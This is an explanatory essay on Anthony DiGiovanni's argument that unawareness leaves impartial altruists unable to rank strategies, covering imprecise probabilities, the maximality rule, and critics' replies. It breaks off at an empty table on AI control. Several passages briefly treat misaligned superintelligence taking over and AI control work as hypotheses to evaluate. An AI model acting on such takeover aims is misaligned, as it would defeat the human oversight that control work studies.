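# DiGiovanni's argument that intuition cannot rank actions by their large-scale impact

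## Cluelessness, unawareness and expected value without a single number

Cluelessness, in moral philosophy, is the predicament of someone who wants to do good but cannot tell which available option has better consequences overall. It is most serious for impartial altruism, the view that all consequences for all beings count, however distant in space or time. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this predicament is nearly universal for impartial altruists. Many possible consequences of our actions have not occurred to us in any detail, and he concludes that impartial altruism therefore gives no reason to prefer one strategy (any course of action under evaluation, including doing nothing) to another. DiGiovanni is a researcher who writes for the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and argument to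 look for ways to do the most good. His four core posts appeared from June 2025 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites the community reads.

If DiGiovanni is right, his argument rules out only one kind of justification, such as a donor's claim that a cause makes the world better, counting everyone. He does not hold that attempts to help do harm on balance, or that all strategies are equally good. Nor does he hold that every choice is a matter of indifference, because people have values besides impartial altruism that can still guide their choices. One reader insisted that giving to an animal charity must be better than killing his own family. DiGiovanni agreed that nobody should do the killing, since other moral norms plainly forbid it, but he denied that anything is obvious about total welfare across the cosmos.

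DiGiovanni argues that strategy A comes out better than strategy B under some plausible ways of assigning exact values to the outcomes and worse under others, and that any choice among these ways is arbitrary.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The argument builds on work by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who in *Cluelessness* (2016) uses the example of a small good deed, helping an old lady across the road. The deed slightly changes when both people reach each later point on their way, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child comes to exist. Everything that child goes on to do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

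Greaves rejects both the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that such effects fade like ripples on a pond and the hope that they cancel out. The number of people whose identity depends on the deed grows from generation to generation. Independent random effects also do not cancel out completely. In a random walk of n equal steps, each up or down with even odds, the expected distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of n. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

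That would be troubling only if people had to choose by actual outcomes. The usual standard is expected value (EV), the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By that standard, the unforeseeable effects cancel out. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Because the two stories get equal probability, they add exactly zero to the difference in EV, and the lady's safe crossing gives helping the higher EV. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves thinks is harmless.

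Her defence relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. In its unrestricted form the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone knows only that a book's cover has a single colour. Splitting the cases into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while counting all the possible colours gives it a much lower one. James Lenman, whose 2000 paper on cluelessness Greaves is answering, rejects the principle. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, because people rightly rely on one when they call a coin toss even or read the results of a medical trial, and that the dictator stories mirror each other so exactly that they fall under it. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a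 problem than Greaves believes. DiGiovanni does not need that stronger claim, since his argument concerns cases without such symmetry.

Greaves calls those cases complex cluelessness. They meet three conditions: there are reasons to expect the unforeseeable consequences of A to be systematically and substantially better than those of B, there are also reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But a child who survives adds to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children, and lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents have. It is hard to determine whether a larger population would be good or bad. Outside funding may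 also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. None of these arguments has an exact counterpart on the other side, and inconclusive arguments for and against a claim do not make its probability one half.

Greaves ends with a doubt about her own example. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all meet the same three conditions, yet few people feel paralysed by them. The donor's discomfort may therefore be a mistake, or it may come from something else. The doubt is fair, and anyone who argues from complex cluelessness needs to explain why funding bednets differs from giving up caffeine.

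### Two charities without a ranking

Greaves explores, without fully endorsing, the view that describing a reasonable person's beliefs in such a case takes a set of probability functions, called a representor, rather than a single function. If the evidence favours neither 30% nor 60% over the other as the probability of some hypothesis, the set includes functions that assign 30% and functions that assign 60%.

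In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2020), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen draws a practical conclusion from this picture. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States. Judged by direct effects alone, the Against Malaria Foundation does far more good per dollar. An average wish costs about $7,500, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life with bednets costs just under $4,500.

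Mogensen does not dispute these figures, but he argues that they account for very little of the difference in EV. Studies disagree about how far lower child mortality reduces births. Larger populations strain the natural world, and they also seem to produce more inventions. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a minute change would affect the difference in EV far more than these figures do. He cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who finds that if we give 1% credence to a very large future population, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

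Mogensen uses the maximality rule to choose between options given a representor. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has higher EV on every function in the representor. (Greaves discusses the same rule under the name "liberal criterion".) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the representor holds just two functions. The first gives a high probability to the extra people being a benefit, so the bednets have an EV of 10 and the wish an EV of 1. The second gives a high probability to lasting damage from overpopulation, so the bednets have an EV of −5 and the wish an EV of 1. Neither charity has the higher EV on both functions, so neither is better. They are not equally good either, because that would require the same EV on every function. They are therefore incomparable, and a donor who cares only about the impartial good may give to either.

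The maximality rule has a known problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with a pair of bets. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second, offered immediately afterwards, pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, yet the rule allows a person with imprecise enough beliefs to decline each bet in turn and forgo the sure gain. A rival rule, which ranks options by their lowest EV on any function in the set, can avoid this result, but it obliges everyone to act as if the worst estimate were correct. Mogensen finds no rule that is better all things considered, and claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

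Mogensen's argument requires a representor wide enough to include at least one function that favours Make-A-Wish, and he admits he cannot prove that a rational person's representor must be so wide. Nobody has a full theory of how much imprecision a given body of evidence calls for. For this step Mogensen relies largely on intuition, which he considers forceful and widely shared, and he says he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings. Relying on intuition is awkward for anyone who argues, as DiGiovanni does, that intuition cannot rank actions at this scale. DiGiovanni's appeal to unawareness can partly replace Mogensen's intuition, because it gives a reason for the probabilities and values to range so widely.

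### What unawareness adds

Unawareness means having no conception of some possible outcomes, or only a coarse one. DiGiovanni represents impartial altruism by a value function, which assigns a number to each possible world. A world is one way the whole cosmos could be, down to every detail. People think in hypotheses rather than worlds, and each hypothesis is a short description that covers a vast range of worlds. One of his examples is "misaligned ASI takes over", where ASI is artificial superintelligence and "misaligned" means that its goals conflict with human values. The AI is far more spiteful in some of the worlds that fit this description than in others, so these worlds differ greatly in value.

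Other worlds fall under no hypothesis that anyone has thought of. The standard remedy is to add a catch-all for all these remaining outcomes, so that the probabilities still sum to one. But we have hardly any idea how well one strategy would do compared with another in outcomes we haven't thought of. These outcomes can matter a great deal. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might have favoured building superintelligence faster to prevent other catastrophes.

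Ordinary uncertainty, by contrast, leaves the trade-offs clear. Suppose B saves two more lives than A in world X, A saves one more life than B in world Y, and Y is three times as likely as X. Nobody knows which world is actual, but we can still compare the actions. B's expected advantage from X is a quarter of two lives, or 0.5, and A's from Y is three quarters of one life, or 0.75, so A has the higher EV. Under unawareness, some terms in this calculation are imprecise and others are missing.

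DiGiovanni calls unawareness a major source of complex cluelessness, but the two are distinct. Demographers have stated the arguments about bednets and population in some detail, for example, and a person could know all of them and still not know how to weigh them. Someone might also agree that unawareness is a problem for EV but deny that it leaves anybody clueless. DiGiovanni knows of only one earlier case for cluelessness that treats unawareness as a separate difficulty, a brief discussion in the philosopher Joe Roussos's 2021 talk *Unawareness for Longtermists*. Roussos had already asked how to put a value on the catch-all.

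In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's decisions. They think unawareness raises no new problem. They grant that a finer description of the possibilities might change an action's EV, and with it the decision. But so might any new information, they argue, and nobody calls a decision irrational merely because a fact unavailable at the time would have changed it. They think an agent can give the catch-all a probability and a value and calculate EV as before.

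The reply is that lacking a fact differs from having only a coarse hypothesis. A person who lacks a fact is unsure which world is actual, but her value function still assigns a number to each candidate. It assigns no number to a coarse hypothesis, because its inputs are complete worlds. She can guess the average value of the worlds the hypothesis covers, but that guess comes from some further model or hunch rather than from her values, so it needs its own defence. The reply does not rule out such a defence, and Greaves and MacAskill could answer that a sensible hunch is defence enough. Still, their analogy with missing information omits the step of defending the guess.

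One critic compared the problem to rolling a die. A die can land in an astronomical number of exact positions that nobody has pictured, yet people still give precise probabilities to its six faces. DiGiovanni accepts this description of dice but denies that the two cases are parallel. A gambler cares only about which face comes up, so all the exact positions that show a four are worth the same to him. An impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being who will ever exist, and a coarse hypothesis leaves out that information.

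### Values that form an interval

When no single expected value is defensible, one can keep all the values that are. DiGiovanni's unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV) is a set of values, one for each admissible way of filling in the details, and is easiest to picture as an interval. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), the third of the core posts, he keeps the unanimity requirement, under which one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every admissible assignment of precise values.

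A strategy with a UEV of [−2, 3] is better than any option with a guaranteed value below −2 and worse than any option with a guaranteed value above 3. It is incomparable to an option with a guaranteed value of 0, because some ways of filling in the details make the strategy better and others make it worse.

A small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it need not make incomparable options comparable. If two options are both worth exactly 0, adding 0.5 to one makes it better. Adding 0.5 to the strategy at [−2, 3] gives [−1.5, 3.5], which still contains 0. Only an improvement of more than 2 would lift the whole interval above zero. DiGiovanni's conclusion rests on incomparability, so it does not require every pair of strategies to balance exactly. If it did, the slightest new consideration would upset it.

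Two strategies can have wide, overlapping intervals and still be clearly ranked. The improved strategy's interval, [−1.5, 3.5], overlaps most of the earlier version's, [−2, 3]. But the two have to be compared on each assignment separately, and the improved version is better by 0.5 on every one.

Another objection is that any world can be turned into any other by steps too small to matter, such as moving one electron a tiny distance. The critic reasoned that neighbouring worlds are surely comparable, so all worlds must be. DiGiovanni answers that single numbers have the same kind of threshold, since some tiny change must take an EV from just above zero to just below it. When the EV is an interval, a tiny change can move its lower end from above zero to below, and a strategy that was better than a guaranteed 0 becomes incomparable with that 0.

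DiGiovanni claims that the evidence and the principles of good reasoning do not single out any number in the range [−2, 3]. Some reasons favour values near the bottom and others favour values near the top, and any exact weighting of them would be arbitrary. This makes the range different from a pollster's margin of error. A pollster who reports support of between 48% and 52% believes that there is a true figure and that a larger sample would narrow the range. If [−2, 3] expressed doubt about a hidden true number, one could assign probabilities to the numbers inside it and take their average, which would give a single EV again.

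Strategies can sometimes be ranked even when their expected values are imprecise. A strategy with an expected value of [1, 4] is better than a sure 0, whichever value in that range is used. DiGiovanni therefore has to show that, when all future effects are counted, the interval for the difference between two strategies nearly always contains zero, and that intuition cannot narrow it enough to exclude zero.

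## Why intuition is trusted in daily life but not about the whole future

People rank most of their options without calculating anything. In his second post, DiGiovanni argues against two versions of the hope that they can also rank actions this way by their large-scale consequences, which mostly determine how good the whole future is from an impartial point of view. He calls these versions Implicit and Explicit.

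On the Implicit view, people can skip the calculation because their intuition tracks whether a strategy is better than inaction, even if they cannot give it an expected value (EV). Someone who holds this view might find it obvious that spreading altruistic values is better than doing nothing. On the Explicit view, intuition supplies the numbers for the calculation. A person guesses the average value of the worlds in which future agents are altruistic and that a campaign is slightly more likely to bring those worlds about than to backfire, then calculates an EV. On either view, intuition has to narrow the interval for the difference in value between two options enough to exclude zero.

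### What makes a sandwich safe

DiGiovanni accepts that intuition can be trusted in daily life. Someone who eats a sandwich hasn't ruled out every way it might kill them, and may never have thought of some of those ways. He gives two reasons why they are still right to eat it.

One reason people can trust intuition in daily life is that they understand the mechanisms involved. They know enough about food and their own bodies to predict the effects of eating a sandwich. Suspecting that a hidden mechanism makes an ordinary sandwich deadly adds an assumption that isn't needed to explain the evidence, which goes against Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. People also discover their everyday mistakes quickly, so they get a feel for familiar systems even when they cannot explain how they work.

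The other reason to trust intuition in daily life is its record of success. People have solved many small problems without fully understanding them, and the surprises were mostly minor variations on what they expected. They can expect the same of the next small problem unless it differs in some particular way.

### Mechanisms nobody has observed

To judge a campaign for a new AI safety rule impartially, one would have to know how it might change the behaviour of AI systems smarter than any person, including in ways nobody intended. One would also have to compare worlds run by different kinds of misaligned AI or by a human dictator, which nobody has seen. What happens next depends on how the winners revise their values, whether rival superintelligences fight, who may claim distant parts of space, and when such arrangements become permanent, and all of these factors interact.

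The value of space colonisation also depends partly on other civilisations. If humans leave a distant region empty, another species may settle it and treat sentient beings better or worse than humans would. DiGiovanni raises stranger questions too, such as how these civilisations would bargain with one another and what would motivate anyone running our world as a simulation. He thinks an impartial altruist cannot ignore such questions just because they sound odd.

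A shorter time horizon doesn't help much. Some altruists focus on the next five to ten years, when they think AI could permanently set the course of the future. But DiGiovanni argues that if AI brings that much change in a decade, they are as badly placed as an altruist in 1900 trying to foresee events a century away. The difficulty comes from the number of unfamiliar paths the future could take, even within a few years.

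DiGiovanni claims that intuitions formed with almost no feedback cannot be exact enough to weigh many plausible good effects against many plausible bad ones. He does not claim that complexity alone makes anyone clueless. His argument is a strong reason to distrust a precise guess, but it does not yet show that the interval contains zero for every pair of strategies, because one large and well-understood effect could outweigh many obscure ones.

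### A record of reversals

Nobody has ever observed how much a strategy changed welfare across the cosmos, so intuition has no known successes at this scale. People have, however, repeatedly discovered that they had missed something big. DiGiovanni infers that they will probably make more such discoveries, and he calls this inference the pessimistic induction.

DiGiovanni takes a historical example from Greaves and MacAskill, who do not share his conclusion. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would perhaps have done best to bring the scientific and industrial revolutions forward, but the benefits of science would not have occurred to them. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, possibly by violence.

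More recent cases come from effective altruism. Early public warnings about advanced AI seemed plainly good, but they also drew attention to how powerful such systems could become, and may have helped bring about the companies that now build them. Developers also train new models on text that includes stories about AI systems turning on people. If making AI safe is harder than making it powerful, and more people want to work on making it powerful, these harms could easily exceed the benefits.

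Campaigners against factory farming have a similar problem. Telling people how intelligent farmed animals are may increase animal suffering, even though it seems helpful. Someone moved by the message may replace pork with chicken or fish, and it takes many more of these smaller animals to supply the same amount of meat.

Historically, technological progress seems to have been good for people. But it looks bad if its main effect now is to speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Some researchers argue, however, that faster AI progress could lower the risk of extinction.

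A strategy can even go from helpful to harmful overall when its benefits only shrink. Suppose that someone who joins project A draws another person away from project B. To use invented numbers, if A's work is worth 10 and B's is worth 9, joining A gains 1. If A's work turns out to be worth only 8, joining A loses 1, although A is still a good project.

Altruists have also kept discovering larger scales of impact. A typical effective altruist starts with global poverty, then learns that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings may vastly outnumber everything alive today. Some go on to consider other universes, because they accept a decision theory on which their choices bear on those of similar agents elsewhere, even without any causal link. At each step, the newly considered beings could outweigh all those considered before, and DiGiovanni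 sees no reason to assume that there are no larger scales left to discover.

DiGiovanni chose these cases because they were reversals, and nobody has counted the judgments that held up, so we can't infer from them how often judgments are reversed. Some of the cases are also open to dispute. When DiGiovanni answered readers' questions in an *AMA* on the EA Forum in July 2026, one reader objected that people had known about these risks all along. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard. In 2015 someone told the reader that MIRI, an early AI risk organisation, was doing net harm for that reason. The reader had probably first read about the problem of small animals in a 2007 post. On this view, people made the ordinary mistake of misjudging known risks.

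DiGiovanni answered that these people were only coarsely aware of the risks, and gave them too little weight because they had not pictured specifically how things would go wrong. He suggested the small animals as perhaps his clearest case. The answer is reasonable, but if misjudging a known risk counts as unawareness, the cases show that people weigh vague dangers badly. They are much weaker evidence of how often something turns up that nobody had imagined, which is what matters for the catch-all.

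Ben West (2026) tries to turn the list into a rate in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a competition entry published for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). He thinks that people who overlook a consideration often have the facts already but have not yet worked out what follows from them. For example, a campaigner can know that people who give up beef eat more small animals, and that small animals spend more days in factory farms per calorie, without connecting the two.

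Let v be the current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let R be the expected total of the squared changes that further thought will make to it. If the thinker cannot predict which way the estimate will move, the probability that it ends up with the opposite sign is at most 1/(1 + v²/R). When R = 1, this limit is one in ten for v = 3 and one in two for v = 1. West estimates R from how much the estimate has moved so far, assuming that the most important considerations tend to come to mind first. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar rule, searching for longer when its choice of best move has recently changed.

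West admits that a persuasive set of data is hard to build and that the bound need not be small. His method also starts from a single number v, and DiGiovanni denies that the evidence supports any such number. Still, West is right to ask for such data. DiGiovanni's cases make it likely that thinkers will reverse some of today's judgments too, but to show that no strategy remains better than the others, DiGiovanni would need to know how common reversals are or give another argument that the interval is wide.

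### What good forecasters can and cannot show

Gregory Lewis, replying to Greaves and Mogensen, defends precise guesses by pointing out that people make them successfully. In December 2017, a public forecasting site posted a question about whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. A careful answer seems to require knowing the politics of 27 countries. Lewis knew very little about them, but a day after the question opened he estimated the chance at 10%.

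No country scheduled a referendum. The site graded forecasts by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so Lewis scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 across his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Ordinary participants comfortably beat chance, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, do better still. Lewis argues that judging the long-run effects of a donation is a similar task, since both involve long chains of uncertain inference and people may be missing the most important consideration, so guesses about which actions are better should also be worth something.

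DiGiovanni grants that intuition takes in more than one would expect, but he thinks forecasting a war differs too much from judging an action's long-run effects for success at the first to show that intuition can be trusted with the second. The length of a war depends on people and governments behaving in fairly familiar ways, and what a forecaster overlooks is usually a variation on something known. The long-run effect of an AI regulation may depend on how a new kind of intelligent agent develops. Deciding whether to fund an AI safety campaign also takes more than estimating the probability that a misaligned AI takes over. A donor has to know whether the campaign's tiny chance of preventing a takeover is larger than its tiny chance of causing one. DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that anyone can estimate such rare effects so precisely. Even after long debate, superforecasters' probabilities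 for AI risk can differ by several orders of magnitude.

Michael Dickens, another entrant in the competition, replies that nobody has direct evidence of how well superforecasters will do in 2027 either. Every forecast applies a past record to a new case. He is right, but next year's elections resemble last year's far more than either resembles the aftermath of superintelligence.

Lewis's scores show that a hunch can be informative even when the person who has it cannot list what might happen, so DiGiovanni cannot dismiss intuition merely because nobody can explain its basis. But nobody has ever scored a forecast about the whole future, so we don't know from these scores whether hunches about it are informative enough to rank strategies. Whether a weak signal would be enough to rank them is a separate dispute.

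### Where the line falls

If people can trust intuition about everyday choices but not about the whole future, there must be a point in between where it stops being trustworthy. DiGiovanni summarizes an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who points out that people always decide with rough models and always overlook things. Presumably they are not clueless in fairly simple decisions, so it is unclear why they should be clueless about the impartial good.

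Dickens makes the same point with the sandwich. Unawareness concerns what a person's model leaves out, and nobody can tell how much that is by inspecting the model. Dickens can think of more ways for a plan about the far future to backfire than for a sandwich to, but he can't count the ways he hasn't thought of. For all he knows, sandwiches carry some enormous danger that everyone has missed. He concludes that eating lunch and acting on a best guess about the far future require the same trust in a model that may be missing something important.

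DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, and he offers a principled threshold. People can trust a ranking until it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Every reasonable way of filling them in leaves the sandwich better than going hungry, but he denies that strategies for improving the whole future pass this test.

Dickens notes that nobody has checked every way that eating a sandwich could turn out. But past meals are evidence even about dangers nobody has thought of, because a deadly flaw in ordinary sandwiches would have killed people whether or not anyone had imagined it. Plans to improve the cosmos have no such record. The sandwich example therefore doesn't refute DiGiovanni's argument, though it leaves open how far beyond everyday decisions intuition can be trusted.

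In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler (2026) imagines a train that stops at a series of decisions, each a little messier than the last. Passengers should stay on as long as they can but get off before the train enters a land where their impartial preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. At the first stop, someone has to decide whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish, which Buhler assumes would be bad. Further along, the choice is whether to stop an attempt to wipe out humanity, first by a superintelligent AI, then by a group of the world's best bioengineers using a pandemic, and then by the leaders of all the nuclear states. The ninth stop, which Buhler tentatively marks as the first realistic decision, is about trying to persuade the US government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously.

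The choices get harder because the attackers become less likely to succeed. People who survived an attempt to wipe them out might guard much better against the next one, so preventing the attempt could raise the risk of extinction later. Buhler compares this to putting out every small forest fire, which can make later fires worse. This possibility is negligible with the superintelligent AI but serious with an American nuclear strike on Russia, which many people would probably survive. Lobbying the government adds further doubts, because it might draw attention away from AI or make rival states more suspicious.

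Buhler uses the early stops to separate two claims. Unconditional cluelessness, as he calls it, is the claim that nobody could be justified in ranking any two actions impartially, even in an imaginary case. Expansive cluelessness is the claim that people alive today would not be justified in doing so in almost every situation they may face. He thinks the button example refutes the unconditional claim. A commenter objected that the example works only because Buhler builds the long-run result into it. If a button merely had "catastrophe" written on it, and the label might be false, the commenter argued, the verdict would no longer be clear. Buhler offered the example of the superintelligent AI instead, in which the outcome is likely but not certain.

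DiGiovanni does not need to defend the unconditional claim. He finds it plausible that people with far more evidence and better models of the cosmos could rank some actions. The line being blurred does not count against him either, since many useful distinctions have blurred edges. But he does have to argue for where the line falls, because his conclusion covers every pair of actions open to people today, and a single realistic pair on the near side of the line would refute it as stated. Buhler does not claim to have found such a pair. The character who explains the train gets off well before the first realistic stop and admits she isn't sure where the border is.

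### Nuclear war as an obvious case

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell (2026) thinks it is easy to find two actions that we can rank by their impartial impact. He holds that it is reasonable to expect starting a nuclear war to be impartially worse than not starting one. He is more confident of this than he is that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true, so he infers that at least one of them is false. DiGiovanni attributes the same kind of objection to Mogensen.

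Chappell compares cluelessness to radical scepticism. Nobody can force a determined sceptic to admit that the external world exists, yet people reasonably go on believing in it. He thinks they may likewise keep their belief about nuclear war without first persuading those who disagree.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive that one action has better total consequences than another. Which total is better depends entirely on how all the consequences add up, so a belief about the total is only as well justified as the beliefs about those consequences.

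A commenter on Chappell's essay developed a similar reply with an imaginary opponent called Anti-Richard, who accepts the same considerations as Chappell but judges that a nuclear war would be good overall. The survivors might build a more peaceful civilisation, or, if nobody survived, aliens with better values might settle the space that humans would have taken. The commenter asks why we should trust one of the two over the other. Chappell answers that one can ask this about any philosophical question, including whether the past is a guide to the future, and that people have to judge for themselves which claims are more credible. The commenter responds that evolution favoured the correct judgment about jumping off cliffs, because people who thought it safe died, but nothing comparable has corrected anyone's judgment about the effects of nuclear war until the end of time.

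Chappell also proposes the general principle that an action's visible short-run value positively predicts its long-run value. Saving a life, for example, should be more likely to help the future than to harm it. The commenter pointed out that humans now cause enormous suffering to farmed animals. If that suffering outweighs the rest of humanity's present effects, the principle counts in favour of human extinction, which Chappell does not seem to advocate. Presumably he too treats the principle as one consideration among many.

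The point about cliffs explains how someone can doubt a verdict about the whole cosmos without doubting everything else, which weakens the comparison with radical scepticism. The case may also seem obvious because other moral norms forbid the act whatever its total effect, just as they forbid killing one's own family. But someone could set those norms aside and still find the impartial verdict more credible than DiGiovanni's premises taken together. Nothing in this exchange shows that this person is irrational, and DiGiovanni's claim that arbitrary rankings are unjustified also rests on a judgment about what is credible.

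## Why a slight signal from intuition does not settle the ranking

Someone can agree that intuition is a poor guide to the whole future and still think it can rank actions, because it only has to be slightly better than chance. If a person's sense that A beats B is right 51% of the time, following it seems better than ignoring it. Lewis draws roughly this conclusion because people's forecasts of political events generally beat chance. This objection is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to put an exact value on the future.

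DiGiovanni (2025) answers in *Should you go with your best guess?* that nobody is in a position to say 51%. Intuitions about the far future may track the truth, but they may also track what is easy to imagine or what a person's friends believe. He mentions research in which random guessing beat undergraduates at forecasting, though he does not infer that intuition is worse than chance. He argues that there are reasons to expect intuition to lead towards the truth and reasons to expect it to lead away, with no clear way to weigh them. An intuition in favour of A is then one more piece of evidence to weigh, and a second intuition about how far to trust the first raises the same question.

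Evidence can be relevant to a question without settling it. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone who can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe hears that the number has reached 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks she should slightly raise every probability in her representor that a pause would lower the risk, but still reach no verdict, because some of them remain below one half. Dickens, who doesn't share this reaction, would say she has a single probability that wavers, because each further bit of thinking moves it more than 6,000 signatures do.

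DiGiovanni may be wrong about how unreliable intuition is, but a small chance of that is not enough to rank A above B. It would be enough if cluelessness made the difference between A and B exactly zero, since any chance that intuition is reliable would then favor the action it recommends. But cluelessness makes the difference an interval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that intuition is reliable and A is better by 1, and that otherwise the difference is [−2, 3]. The overall difference is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [−2, 3], or [−1.7, 2.8], which still contains zero. The chance that intuition is reliable would have to exceed two thirds before A came out better.

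### Weighting the values in the interval

If some values in [−2, 3] feel more plausible than others, we could give them more weight, but the ranking then depends on the weights we choose. Weighting 3 and −2 equally gives an average of 0.5, so A ranks higher, while weighting them 0.3 and 0.7 gives −0.5, so B does. DiGiovanni asks what justifies one set of weights over another. If the evidence doesn't single out a value, he sees no reason to expect it to single out the weights.

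Equal weights can give different results depending on where one applies them, even though they seem neutral. Suppose a pause helps only if two things both happen, and each has a probability between 0.4 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities gives a range from 0.16 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.58. Taking the midpoints first gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The pause is therefore more likely than not to help under the first method, but not under the second.

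DiGiovanni admits that the ends of his intervals are arbitrary too. He thinks this is a smaller fault than settling on one number, because the ends only mark a vague boundary. But if an interval reached only just below zero, a slightly different endpoint would change the verdict from "incomparable" to "better", so he needs intervals that extend well past zero on both sides.

Someone might object that a best guess is always available. The AI researcher Nate Soares imagines a game in which a player with a gun to his head has to name an exact minute. Soares thinks the player should name the best minute he can, and that all decisions are bets of this kind. DiGiovanni agrees that the player should name a minute but denies that a forced answer has to express a belief. Ordinary choices also force people only to act, so a donor can choose a charity out of compassion without any view about which charity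 does more good across the cosmos.

So the need to act doesn't prove that people have a best guess about total consequences. But Dickens says he cannot imagine comparing two cases and finding them neither equally plausible nor one more plausible than the other, and the argument about weights gives him little reason to doubt this. He also denies that a guess is arbitrary just because nobody can justify it formally, since mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. DiGiovanni clarified in September 2026 that he doesn't demand formal proof. He calls a ranking arbitrary when, on balance, it is no better justified than a different verdict. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it seems, because mathematicians eventually learn from proofs and counterexamples which of their hunches were right.

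### Whether precise guesses lead to better decisions

Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman, whom DiGiovanni quotes in his June 2026 summary of the argument, defend best guesses on practical grounds. Lewis holds that people make better decisions when they try to maximise expected value with precise numbers, and Shulman holds that coarser probabilities worsen decisions and predictions. Lewis also notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) that even Greaves allows that simply estimating the totals and choosing the best option may be correct.

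DiGiovanni asks what "better decisions" means here. Comparing methods by how much good they achieve on average over many decision problems requires someone to choose the problems and decide how much each one counts. That amounts to adopting a precise probability distribution, which is what is in dispute.

This reply answers a claim about decisions in general, but not the evidence from forecasting, where scores measure accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known. Lewis points out that superforecasters' scores get significantly worse when their probabilities are rounded to the nearest 10%, but not to the nearest 5%. DiGiovanni accepts that such precision can be informative, but doubts that this holds for the far future, where the sign of an action's effect may depend on the third decimal place or beyond.

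The standard that nobody should pass up a sure gain doesn't depend on a choice of decision problems. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) applies this standard to a pair of bets that together guarantee a gain, and concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. DiGiovanni replies that someone with a representor can take both bets, because the maximality rule permits declining them but never requires it. Elga's argument also doesn't establish which exact probability to adopt.

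*The Learning Trap* (2026), a competition entry that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote and a software engineer submitted, tests the practical claim with simulated agents. One agent had exact probabilities, and another had a representor and picked at random among the options that the maximality rule allowed. Each had 500 chances to choose among ten projects and a safe option worth zero, and saw noisy results from the projects it tried. Across 300 runs, the first agent earned about 661 on average and the second about 670, so exact probabilities brought no advantage.

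In a simulation without feedback, exact guesses did no better than coin tosses. The program guaranteed this by making the guesses independent of the truth, so the result can't show whether real intuitions carry a slight signal.

### Building the UEV model

If intuition can't rank actions, an explicit calculation might. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni starts with a list of hypotheses, including "misaligned ASI takes over", and adds the catch-all. He then divides each hypothesis into finer versions. For example, after a takeover the AI might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it. These versions are still only sketches of worlds, but one can give each a value, say 0 for the paperclips and 10 for the shared universe.

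The argument next uses a set of probability functions. One function gives the paperclips a probability of 0.8 and the shared universe 0.2, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If there were no other possibilities, the EV would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 under the first function and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the second. The UEV is the set of these EVs.

Suppose doing nothing has an EV of 2 on one probability function and 8 on another. A campaign that raises the probability of the shared universe by 0.1 on both functions has EVs of 3 and 9. The campaign is better than doing nothing because its EV is higher by 1 on each function, even though the two ranges of EVs overlap heavily. Now suppose a rival campaign raises the probability of the shared universe by 0.1 on the first function but lowers it by 0.1 on the second. Its EVs are 3 and 7, so it is incomparable with doing nothing, since it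 gains 1 on the first function and loses 1 on the second.

### An AI safety example

DiGiovanni applies the model to AI control, work on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He assumes that this work matters mainly because it affects whose values become permanent before civilisation spreads through space. The table gives his ranges for how much the work changes the probability of each future and for how good each future is on an arbitrary scale.

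| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
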